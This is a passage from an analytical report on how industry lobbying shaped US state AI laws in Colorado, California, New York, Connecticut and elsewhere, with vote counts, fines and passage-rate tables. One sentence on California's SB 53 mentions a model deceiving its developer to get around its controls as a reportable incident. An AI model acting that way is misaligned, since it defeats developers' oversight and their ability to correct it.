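The lobbyists of August 2025 did not necessarily remove those duties. Rodriguez's bill that month was already mostly about disclosure, which suggests he had given up much of the 2024 approach before the final weekend of talks. The deal that collapsed, as far as reporters described it, was also a lot like the law that passed nine months later, with both centred on simpler disclosures and a right to correct personal data. The clearest difference is liability. The 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers and, under a clause legislators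 added, creates no new joint liability.

The special-session lobbying therefore seems to have won developers more time and protection from joint liability. The two postponements together gave companies eleven extra months, from February 2026 to January 2027. These gains are significant, but they are only part of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 laws.

### Separating the causes

The liability clause is the best evidence of industry influence in the case. A sponsor announced a deal, technology companies objected to the clause, the deal collapsed, and the later law left the clause out. Under the process-tracing test described earlier, public records usually don't show a cause much more clearly than this. The Colorado Chamber's objection weakens the evidence slightly, since local businesses might have blocked the clause on their own.

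The governor's own views probably mattered more to the decision to revise the law at all. Polis announced his reservations when he signed it, called the special session and set up the work group whose ideas the 2026 law largely follows. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* credited that group with many of the bill's provisions. Polis is a former technology entrepreneur and may have doubted AI regulation without any lobbying. But trade groups had lobbied him before he signed, and his letter doesn't show how much they influenced him.

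Weiser was also "already skeptical" of the law before the suit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. He had signed the 2024 letter promising changes and, in May 2025, another with Polis and Denver's mayor asking for a delay. So his quick agreement to stop enforcement doesn't show that xAI intimidated him. He also had little reason to spend money defending a law that legislators were about to replace.

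xAI's lawsuit came too late to explain the content of the work group's proposal. It could still have encouraged legislators to pass the proposal quickly, and a lawyer advising them would have noticed that the new text removed xAI's main targets, including the definition of algorithmic discrimination and its exception for diversity. However, the suit also relieved some of the pressure to act. Once the court had suspended enforcement, companies no longer faced a real deadline on 30 June.

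Federal pressure is harder to rule out. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado and came while the work group was meeting. It may have strengthened the members who wanted a narrower law. But Colorado's leaders had already promised about eighteen months earlier, under President Biden, to revise the law. The repeal did not satisfy the administration. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still cited the Colorado law, which legislators had repealed in May.

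Local hospitals, schools and small firms also complained that the 2024 law was vague or duplicated rules they already followed. The 2026 law addresses several of these complaints. It exempts most health-care organisations except when they make employment decisions, and it lets schools use the procedures they already have for student records. Hospitals and schools operate in nearly every legislator's district, so they would probably have won some changes even if AI developers had hired no lobbyists.

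Without any industry lobbying, Colorado would therefore probably still have revised its law, probably with stronger liability for developers. It is much less certain that the duty of care would have survived. The case fits the earlier prediction that a law covering both developers and deployers is hard to keep.

### The rules and the court case since May

SB 26-189 moved part of the dispute to Weiser's office, which must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. The office took informal comments until 13 July and published a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, broadly, companies between a tool's original maker and the business that uses it. The office published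 a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

The same rules will cover the Chatbot Safety Act, which legislators passed in 2026, during the session in which they narrowed the state's broad AI law. It requires companies that run chatbots to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and have a plan for users who talk about suicide.

The revised draft lets a company rebut the presumption of material influence by showing, for instance, that a person independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw welcomed that change but objected to other provisions. Deployers would have to name each source of the personal data they used, including individual data brokers, and Crenshaw asked the office to accept categories of sources instead. Deployers would also have to show people the final score or ranking that a tool gave them, and Crenshaw asked the office to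 let them withhold the scores. When another company held the data, the deployer would have 15 days to send the person a list of everyone who had it, and Crenshaw asked for 45.

Some of this is a fair complaint about cost, but Crenshaw understated the statute when he objected to the draft's detailed standard for human review. He wrote that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but it also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not defer to it automatically. He also welcomed the draft's confirmation that people cannot demand corrections to scores and predictions, a limit legislators had already written into the law.

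Both businesses and advocacy groups took part in the hearing. The privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified. The final rules will be better evidence of who influenced the office than the October draft is.

The court case is still open. The April order covers SB 26-189 as well as the law it replaced, and it protects companies generally, not just xAI. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction, and Weiser's office may not penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the office adopts the rules on 1 January and xAI uses all its time, it will file on 29 January. Even if the court ruled that same day, the attorney general could never penalise violations that occurred before 13 February, and courts rarely rule that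 fast. The new law will therefore bind companies from 1 January, but at first they will face no state penalty for breaking it.

xAI may have to rewrite its complaint, since it attacked language that no longer exists, and the docket showed no such filing by mid-November. Weiser won't be in office to answer it. Voters chose Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, as the next attorney general in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She will inherit rules written under Weiser and an agreement not to enforce them that he made before the law existed.

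## California and New York: safety laws passed in weaker form

Colorado's legislators passed a strong AI law and later replaced it. California's governor vetoed a strong safety bill and signed a weaker one a year later. New York's governor signed her state's bill only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Congress has not required either. But both laws demand much less than earlier drafts did, and the most important cuts were made in private.

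### The 2024 veto

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have required developers to address catastrophic risks in advance. Before training a frontier model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess the risks, add reasonable safeguards and submit to an outside audit. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill. A developer could also have been liable for a catastrophe that its model caused.

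The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. Opponents such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator argued that liability would crush small developers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, also opposed it. Its supporters included Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and Elon Musk, whose company xAI later sued to stop Colorado's law. Anthropic gave the California bill cautious support.

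Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without enough attention to whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he appointed experts to advise on a better law, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

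Transformer concluded that Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure" in his veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects developers partly by the size of their models and ignores where people use them, which fits badly with his stated reason for the veto. The clearest difference is that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for catastrophes, so liability probably mattered more to Newsom than how the bill selected developers. That doesn't show that lobbying changed his mind. A state watchdog, the Little Hoover Commission, reported that AI could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030, and a governor might protect such an industry without being lobbied.

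### How SB 53 lost its audits

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025. Transformer noted that their recommendations mostly matched the policies he had vetoed, except that they hardly discussed liability. Wiener used the report to expand SB 53. The Senate had already voted 37–0 for the original, narrower bill, which aimed to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster.

The bill was strongest in July, after the Assembly's privacy committee added to it. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and report any critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days. Those incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), even if the theft hurt no one. Each developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its own plan. The committee set audits to start in 2030 so that auditing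 firms would have time to grow.

SB 53 then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee put it in the suspense file, where bills wait until members decide in private which ones the full Assembly may vote on. The bill came out on 29 August without the audits, and its revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million.

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. By the time it reached a vote, the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors or employees outside critical safety jobs. Developers now had to report stolen model weights only if the theft led to a death or injury.

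That last change removed most of the law's value as an early warning. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. A stolen model might therefore cause harm long after the theft, and the state would not hear of the theft until then. The law does still require early warning in one case. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

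One amendment made the bill stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, asked Wiener at a hearing why the casualty threshold was so high, and the September text lowered it to 50.

The public record doesn't show who asked for the cuts. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said they came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and that his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about individual edits. It also reports that legislative officials then refused to release his correspondence with the industry, citing an exemption in the state's open-records law. These gaps rule out the strongest form of process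 tracing.

Industry pressure is the most likely reason the audits disappeared, because the other explanations are weak. An appropriations committee is supposed to consider what a bill costs the state, but developers would have paid for the audits, and smaller fines save the state nothing. Outside assessment was also one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts. Auditing firms were scarce, but the 2030 start date had already addressed that. The pressure may have worked through Newsom's office, or Newsom may have wanted a lighter bill anyway.

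OpenAI made its main request publicly on 11 August, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. That would have left California with little to enforce against any company that had signed. The final law includes a small part of the request. The state may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

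Anthropic gave Wiener technical help and endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Meta, which had just launched a super PAC to fight state AI rules, called it "a positive step".

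By then, a large developer gave up little by supporting SB 53. Most already published safety policies and descriptions of their models, though not consistently. The law requires them to keep doing so and to follow the policies they publish. This constrains a company that wants to abandon its safety plan because a rival has moved faster, but SB 1047 would have required much more.

### New York's rewrite

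New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had written a stricter bill. It banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let state officials read most of what companies redacted from their published safety plans.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until late December to sign or veto the RAISE Act. In December she sent the sponsors a redraft that replaced the whole text with the wording of SB 53, according to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One person who had read the redraft described the message as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back into the bill, and Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes. The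 amended law was ready in March 2026.

The table compares the three versions with SB 53. Its sources are Lapowsky's account, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) and a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Hochul's redraft, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
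| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as redraft | Same as redraft |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Incidents to report | Those that show an increased risk of harm | Mostly those that have already done harm | Same as redraft | Same as redraft |
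| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to fewer events. If a developer discovered on Monday that someone had stolen a model's weights, the June 2025 text gave it until Thursday to tell the state. Under the amended law, it has nothing to report unless the theft leads to a death or injury, and the 72 hours run from when it learns of that. The sponsors did win a clause that starts the 72 hours once a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, which helps when the facts are unclear but doesn't extend the requirement to thefts that have hurt nobody.

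Because the threshold is now based on revenue instead of training costs, a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a powerful model before it sells much, and escape the heaviest duties. Hochul's redraft also left out a provision on companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors had included it to cover developers such as China's DeepSeek.

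In other respects New York now goes further than California. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, funded by a fee on them. Before operating a frontier model in the state, the largest developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners, and they must file again every two years. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, so it could restore some of the lost early warnings without a new law. That would need the governor's support, though, because the governor nominates the head of the department.

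San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions New York borrowed are about 95% identical to California's text, and called the amendment a "wholesale rewrite". Morrison Foerster wrote that the law's core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". Both descriptions are fair, because companies still have to publish and follow a safety plan, as the June 2025 text required, but the provisions that would have let the state act before an accident are mostly gone.

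### Why Hochul's draft went so far

The simplest explanation for the redraft is that Hochul feared the industry's political spending or was swayed by its donations. The American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025, including over $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before her decision. In the week that Lapowsky reported on the redraft, the super PAC Leading the Future began attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one of Lapowsky's sources said. Hochul had also travelled to San Francisco to raise money for her re-election, with help from the investor Ron Conway and from Julie Samuels, the president of the trade group Tech:NYC, which had lobbied against the bill.

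Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations.

But supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul, including nearly $250,000 at an October fundraiser that Bores co-hosted. Of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it, and 84% of New Yorkers favoured it in polls. Hochul's spokeswoman said that donations have no effect on the governor's decisions. Such denials are routine, but donors on both sides gave to Hochul, so donations alone don't predict her decision.

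The redraft also went further than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. Two anonymous sources told Lapowsky that the group had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul ignored those preferences. If she had only been doing Tech:NYC a favour, she would have kept the wording it liked. Both sources disliked the redraft, and Tech:NYC declined to comment, but the sources had little reason to make the lobby look more moderate than it was.

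The industry explanation could still hold if it extends beyond Tech:NYC to national investors and developers. They wanted any state rules to be uniform, and a word-for-word copy of California's SB 53 served that aim better than a compromise with local companies. Since those developers already had to follow SB 53, a copy would have added almost nothing to their costs. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the copy and vetoing the bill.

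Hochul may also have opened with an extreme offer because she expected to meet the sponsors halfway. The final text does lie between the sponsors' bill and her proposal, though closer to hers. She may have had her own reasons for wanting to match California. President Trump had said that week that he would sign an order against the "patchwork" of state laws, and New York would be less exposed if its law matched another large state's.

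These explanations can all be partly true. Industry pressure probably helps explain why Hochul reopened a popular bill that had passed easily. It explains the exact text less well, because she took that from a law California's governor had already signed. The industry's earlier success in California therefore also influenced New York's law.

### Two governors and their leverage

In both states, a bill with large majorities still depended on the governor. SB 53 passed each chamber with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one in more than forty years. Wiener therefore had to write a bill that Newsom would sign. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote one of the 2025 chatbot bills, told Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, that a bill protects nobody unless the governor signs it.

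A company that cannot persuade a majority of legislators can still persuade a governor, and private negotiations make this easier. New York's governor could wait until the end of the year to act on a bill passed in June, which gave the industry six months to campaign. She could then negotiate chapter amendments without publishing the drafts. California's suspense file also hides the reasons for changes, but the changes appear in the bill before legislators vote on it.

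The New York legislature kept its agreement with Hochul even after she had signed the RAISE Act and could no longer veto it. If the legislature had not passed the agreed changes by 19 March, the original Act would have taken effect, including the $30 million fines. Gounardes's spokesman said that failing to pass them would mean the legislature was not doing its job. Sponsors also have a reason to keep such promises, since a governor who couldn't trust them would veto their next bill.

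Governors with national ambitions or an election ahead may need the industry's money. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in 2025 that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry." But governors also need voters, so the industry's opponents can focus their pressure on the governor too. Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, publicly supported regulation and spoke at an event that advocates held to promote child-safety bills. By 2026, voters had grown much more worried about AI, and Newsom signed several kinds of bills he had earlier refused.

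### Chatbots, work and data centres

Two California chatbot bills from 2025 show how the industry can use a mild bill to defeat a strict one. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children AI companions that could foreseeably cause harm, such as by encouraging suicide. Padilla's SB 243 required companies to tell users when they were talking to a machine, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to take reasonable measures to keep sexual content from minors.

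Several industry groups opposed both bills at first, then supported SB 243 as the alternative after Padilla made concessions. He dropped outside audits, exempted products such as video games and smart speakers, and postponed some duties. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's paediatricians then withdrew their support. Two people who knew about the private talks told Lima-Strong that the late amendments were made in consultation with Newsom's office. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 a few hours later, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

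Four industry groups active on the two bills reported spending a total of about $500,000 to lobby on these and other bills in the first half of 2025. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California reported about $96,000, about a fifth as much. The industry total doesn't include advertising.

A year later Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators that fail to act could be liable. The law honours Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law and said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". AB 1064 could have ended minors' access,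 whereas SB 1119 lets developers keep their young users.

Newsom signed twelve other child-safety bills on the same day. One stops social media companies from offering features such as infinite scroll to users under 16. Meta and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, both objected to it. The foundation argued that the law would in effect ban teenagers from social media. Groups that don't share a company's interests can oppose the same bill, which is another reason not to attribute every veto to the industry.

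Broad rules on automated decisions did worse than narrow ones. A bill to require disclosure when AI helps decide matters such as housing and education failed to pass in 2025, though its supporters planned to try again. That year Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. In September 2026 he signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely only on AI for those decisions. The Governor of California's press release *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists other new laws for particular settings. Employers must disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff, and developers of clinical decision tools must take reasonable steps to reduce bias.

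Unions had sought the worker bills, and the state labour federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, celebrated four of them at the signing. These laws fit Anzia's point that business often faces strong unions in state politics. They are also modest. An employer can comply with SB 947 by having a manager review the software's recommendation, and the surveillance law covers workplace bathrooms, according to the governor's office.

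Data-centre bills give the clearest sign that public attention can counter industry lobbying. In 2025 four bills to regulate data centres died or lost much of their content after industry lobbying, and Newsom vetoed one that would have made operators disclose their water use. In August 2026 legislators sent him two water-disclosure bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* (2026). Companies had spent heavily to oppose that year's data-centre bills. *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) found that Amazon and Anthropic were among the companies lobbying, but that the biggest spender was the electricity company Pacific Gas & Electric, which had just recorded its second-largest lobbying quarter since 1999.

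Newsom signed seven data-centre bills on 21 September. They require operators to disclose water use and pay for electricity grid upgrades, and they add environmental review (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). He had rejected water disclosure less than a year earlier, and the industry had kept lobbying since. The obvious change was in public opinion. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, and a July poll found similar opposition in California. Newsom was also leaving office and, as CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) notes, widely expected to run for president, so he had more need to please voters outside the state.

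Advocates had won at least one clear victory before the backlash. In 2025 Newsom signed AB 566, which requires browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to pass on personal data. He had vetoed a similar bill in 2024, and Google campaigned against this one. CalMatters (2025) counted it among the year's outright wins because it kept its main requirement. Most of the other bills did worse. Only one of that year's six bills on algorithmic pricing became law, and all it does is stop platforms from forcing business customers to use the platforms' recommended prices.

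### Splits among the companies

The audits dropped from SB 53 partly returned in September 2026, with the support of two leading developers. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 2029. Auditors must be financially independent of the companies they check. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, unlike a 2026 Illinois law. But if California later requires audits, it will already have rules for who may carry them out.

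Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance opposed them because they would create a separate California system before national and international standards were ready. Within a year, OpenAI had gone from asking for an exemption from SB 53 to supporting new state laws. The 2026 laws placed little direct burden on it, and on the day Newsom signed them it also urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements for the most capable models. This is consistent with OpenAI accepting state rules as a model for federal ones, though it may also have changed its view of the risks. On 18 September, Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

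A trade group that calls a bill unworkable is less convincing when a company that would have to obey it disagrees, and in 2025 Wiener could cite Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. Developers can also influence a bill by helping to write it. Mebust confirmed that Anthropic had given technical help on SB 53, but the public record doesn't show which provisions this affected or whether it weakened any of them.

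## AI bills in the other states

Most state AI bills get far less attention than Colorado's, California's and New York's did, and most fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table also includes counts of AI bills from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* and UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, and counts of state bills on all subjects from Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) and Stowe and Xu's *2025 State Sessions Recap* (2025).

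| Bills | Counted by | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | CCIA | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| AI, 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| AI, 2024 | MultiState | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| AI, 2020–2025 | UC Davis | 1,116 | 175 | 16% |
| All subjects, to mid-2025 | Quorum | 130,120 | 15,951 | 12% |
| All subjects, 2025 sessions | Stowe and Xu | About 135,500 | Nearly 29,000 | 21% |

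AI bills passed as often as other bills by Quorum's count, but only a little over half as often by Stowe and Xu's. Stowe and Xu's higher pass rate for bills in general is probably the fairer baseline, because Quorum stopped counting earlier in the year.

The 2026 figures are less complete. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, had counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by the spring, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* (2026). Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July. If that total grows by the same proportion as it did in the second half of 2025, the year will end with about 143 laws, a little under 10% of the 1,500 bills. Van Erven (2026) calculated in *2026 State Session Recap Report* that the median state had enacted 19.5% of its bills on all subjects by mid-August.

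### Why a low passage rate proves little

AI bills cluster in states that pass few bills of any kind. The UC Davis researchers found that New York, New Jersey and California introduced the most AI bills, while Texas, Maryland and Georgia enacted the most. New York passes about 9% of all its bills and New Jersey 3%, compared with 41% in Maryland and 33% in Georgia. If legislators introduced 70 AI bills in states that pass 5% of all bills and 30 in states that pass 30%, 12 or 13 of the 100 would become law at those rates, even if nobody lobbied on them.

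Van Erven's figures suggest that this matters a lot. In the 15 states that enacted the most laws, between 20% and 36% of bills passed in every subject, including a digital category that covers AI, privacy and online platforms. This is a rough check, because the sample leaves out California and bills on AI in hiring are counted under employment.

The ordinary rate also includes many bills that nobody opposes. Alex Valdez, a Colorado legislator, told Stowe and Xu that about 60% of his state's bills are clean-ups and routine updates, and that the hundred or so large policy bills each year are more likely to fail. An AI bill that puts duties on companies belongs in the second group. Counting by bill number can also mark a bill as failed when its content passed in another bill. For example, Connecticut's 2026 AI law included parts of two bills that the governor had requested.

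Many AI laws place no requirements on the industry, so a high passage rate doesn't show that the industry is weak either. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank disputing White House claims about a flood of state rules, found that only 26 of 136 AI laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only bills that could affect private developers and users of AI, and about 9% of those 210 bills became law.

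Companies write some of these bills. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compared the text of AI bills with a model bill from Workday, which sells personnel software, and with one from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. A state that enacted Workday's text would add to the count of AI laws while giving Workday what it wanted.

Congress passes an even smaller share of its bills. By Quorum's count, it enacted 28 of 6,638 in the first part of 2025, or 0.4%, so states passed bills at about 29 times the federal rate. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, reports that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. The periods and definitions differ, but the states' lead on AI is no larger than their lead on bills in general, so it isn't evidence that AI companies are especially weak in the states.

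### What predicts passage

Several teams have looked for what separates the AI bills that pass from those that fail. None of them measured lobbying.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated each state's chance of adopting its first AI law in a given year, dropping states from that analysis once they had one. Adoption was less likely when unemployment and inflation were high, perhaps because legislators feared looking careless about jobs. It was somewhat more likely in states with larger economies and in those under full Democratic control, though the statistical evidence for both was weak. A legislature's professionalism made no detectable difference, which is mildly surprising given Hertel-Fernandez's work on ready-made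 bills, but with only 27 laws the study could detect only large effects.

The same team examined more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support AI bills that protected consumers, while votes on economic development bills showed no clear party pattern. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period, and faster than votes on other subjects.

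Khan and colleagues studied 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. Their model first estimates a bill's chance of reaching a floor vote, then the chance that a bill that reaches one becomes law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to reaching a floor vote, and support from both parties mattered most for passage after that. Lobbying of committee chairs could explain why referral was a barrier, but so could a crowded calendar.

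*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 bills tracked by the Brookings Institution to October 2025. The team looked for combinations of six conditions, such as income, education and party, shared by states with similar results. One combination associated with bills not passing was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate. The team speculated that powerful technology companies in such states persuade legislators to stall. But states with stronger business conditions had fewer failed bills, and the team suggested that companies help legislators write better ones. The team did not observe companies doing either.

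The UC Davis group's preliminary results suggest that a state is more likely to pass an AI law after its neighbours do. Parinandi and colleagues found no such effect in the earlier years. If the effect is real, a company's success or failure in one state could affect neighbouring states, which makes it harder to treat the fifty legislatures as separate tests of industry influence.

### Which kinds of law pass

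The industry resists some AI laws more than others. The table's resistance ratings are a judgement based on who must comply and on the public positions of companies and trade groups.

| Type of law | Who must comply | Industry resistance | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use and oversight | Mostly state agencies | Low | 44 of 114 such bills had passed by October 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mostly people who make or share the images | Low | Laws in states run by either party |
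| Health | Insurers and health providers | Moderate, mainly from insurers | At least six laws on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026 |
| Companion chatbots | Companies that run them | High against age checks, lower against warnings | 14 laws from more than 100 bills by July 2026 |
| Frontier models | A few of the largest developers | High at first, now divided | Three states |
| Broad rules on automated decisions | Developers and deployers in most industries | Highest | Replaced in Colorado, vetoed in Virginia, dropped in Connecticut and Texas |

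In the Brookings data, government bills had the highest pass rate, at 38.6%, compared with 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust. When Brookings first counted in 2025, sexual deepfake bills were the most common type, but none had become law. Connecticut was among the states that then acted. It made deepfake revenge porn a crime in the same session in which it abandoned its rules for businesses, Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* reported.

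Chatbot laws have spread faster than other state AI laws. In 2025, California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner. By July 2026, six states fully controlled by Democrats and eight fully controlled by Republicans had passed chatbot or similar laws that year. Most build on the California and New York laws. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strict age checks and parental supervision. Oregon's law was the first to let private citizens sue, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups.

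Chatbot bills have spread partly because of public worry about children and partly because of federal policy. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws said that Congress should leave child safety to the states, so a Republican legislator could back a chatbot bill without defying him. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that CCIA itself now describes state interest in AI as bipartisan. The chatbot laws were a defeat for companies that wanted none, but several trade groups had supported the California law, SB 243, as the milder option.

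Frontier AI bills appeared in at least six more states in 2026, but only Illinois enacted one. Its law follows California's and New York's but adds mandatory outside audits from 2028, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. The audits conflict with the industry's interest in uniform state rules, but OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the law. The company described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the country.

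### Connecticut: signed on the third attempt

Connecticut's Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, and both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. He worried the bills would hurt the state's technology sector. The sponsor, Senator James Maroney, succeeded in 2026 with Senate Bill 5, which passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, according to CT Mirror (2026).

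CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March and on 7 May asked Lamont to veto it. NetChoice, another technology trade group, had made the same request the day before. NetChoice (2026) argued that the bill violated free speech, duplicated existing law and added to a patchwork of state rules. Its longest objections concerned social media, including a health warning that must fill 75% of the screen for thirty seconds on a user's first visit each day. It also objected to a clause under which an employer's use of an AI tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Lamont signed the bill on 29 May.

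The letters asking for a veto failed, but SB 5 was already much weaker than its predecessors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a set of targeted duties instead of one framework for high-risk systems. From October 2027, employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions about workers, but they don't have to assess the tool's risks, and the law has no separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). Frontier developers must protect whistleblowers, but they don't have to produce safety plans or incident reports.

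Lamont's earlier threats are the most direct explanation for the narrower text. In exchange for his support in 2026, Maroney's bill included the governor's own proposals on children's use of social media and chatbots and on a "sandbox" where companies can test products under lighter rules. It is unclear how far companies shaped Lamont's views. He is a former cable television entrepreneur and, like Polis in Colorado, may have needed little persuading. The result in Connecticut was worse for the industry than having no law, but it avoided the most expensive duties in the bill that the Senate first passed.

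### Texas and Virginia

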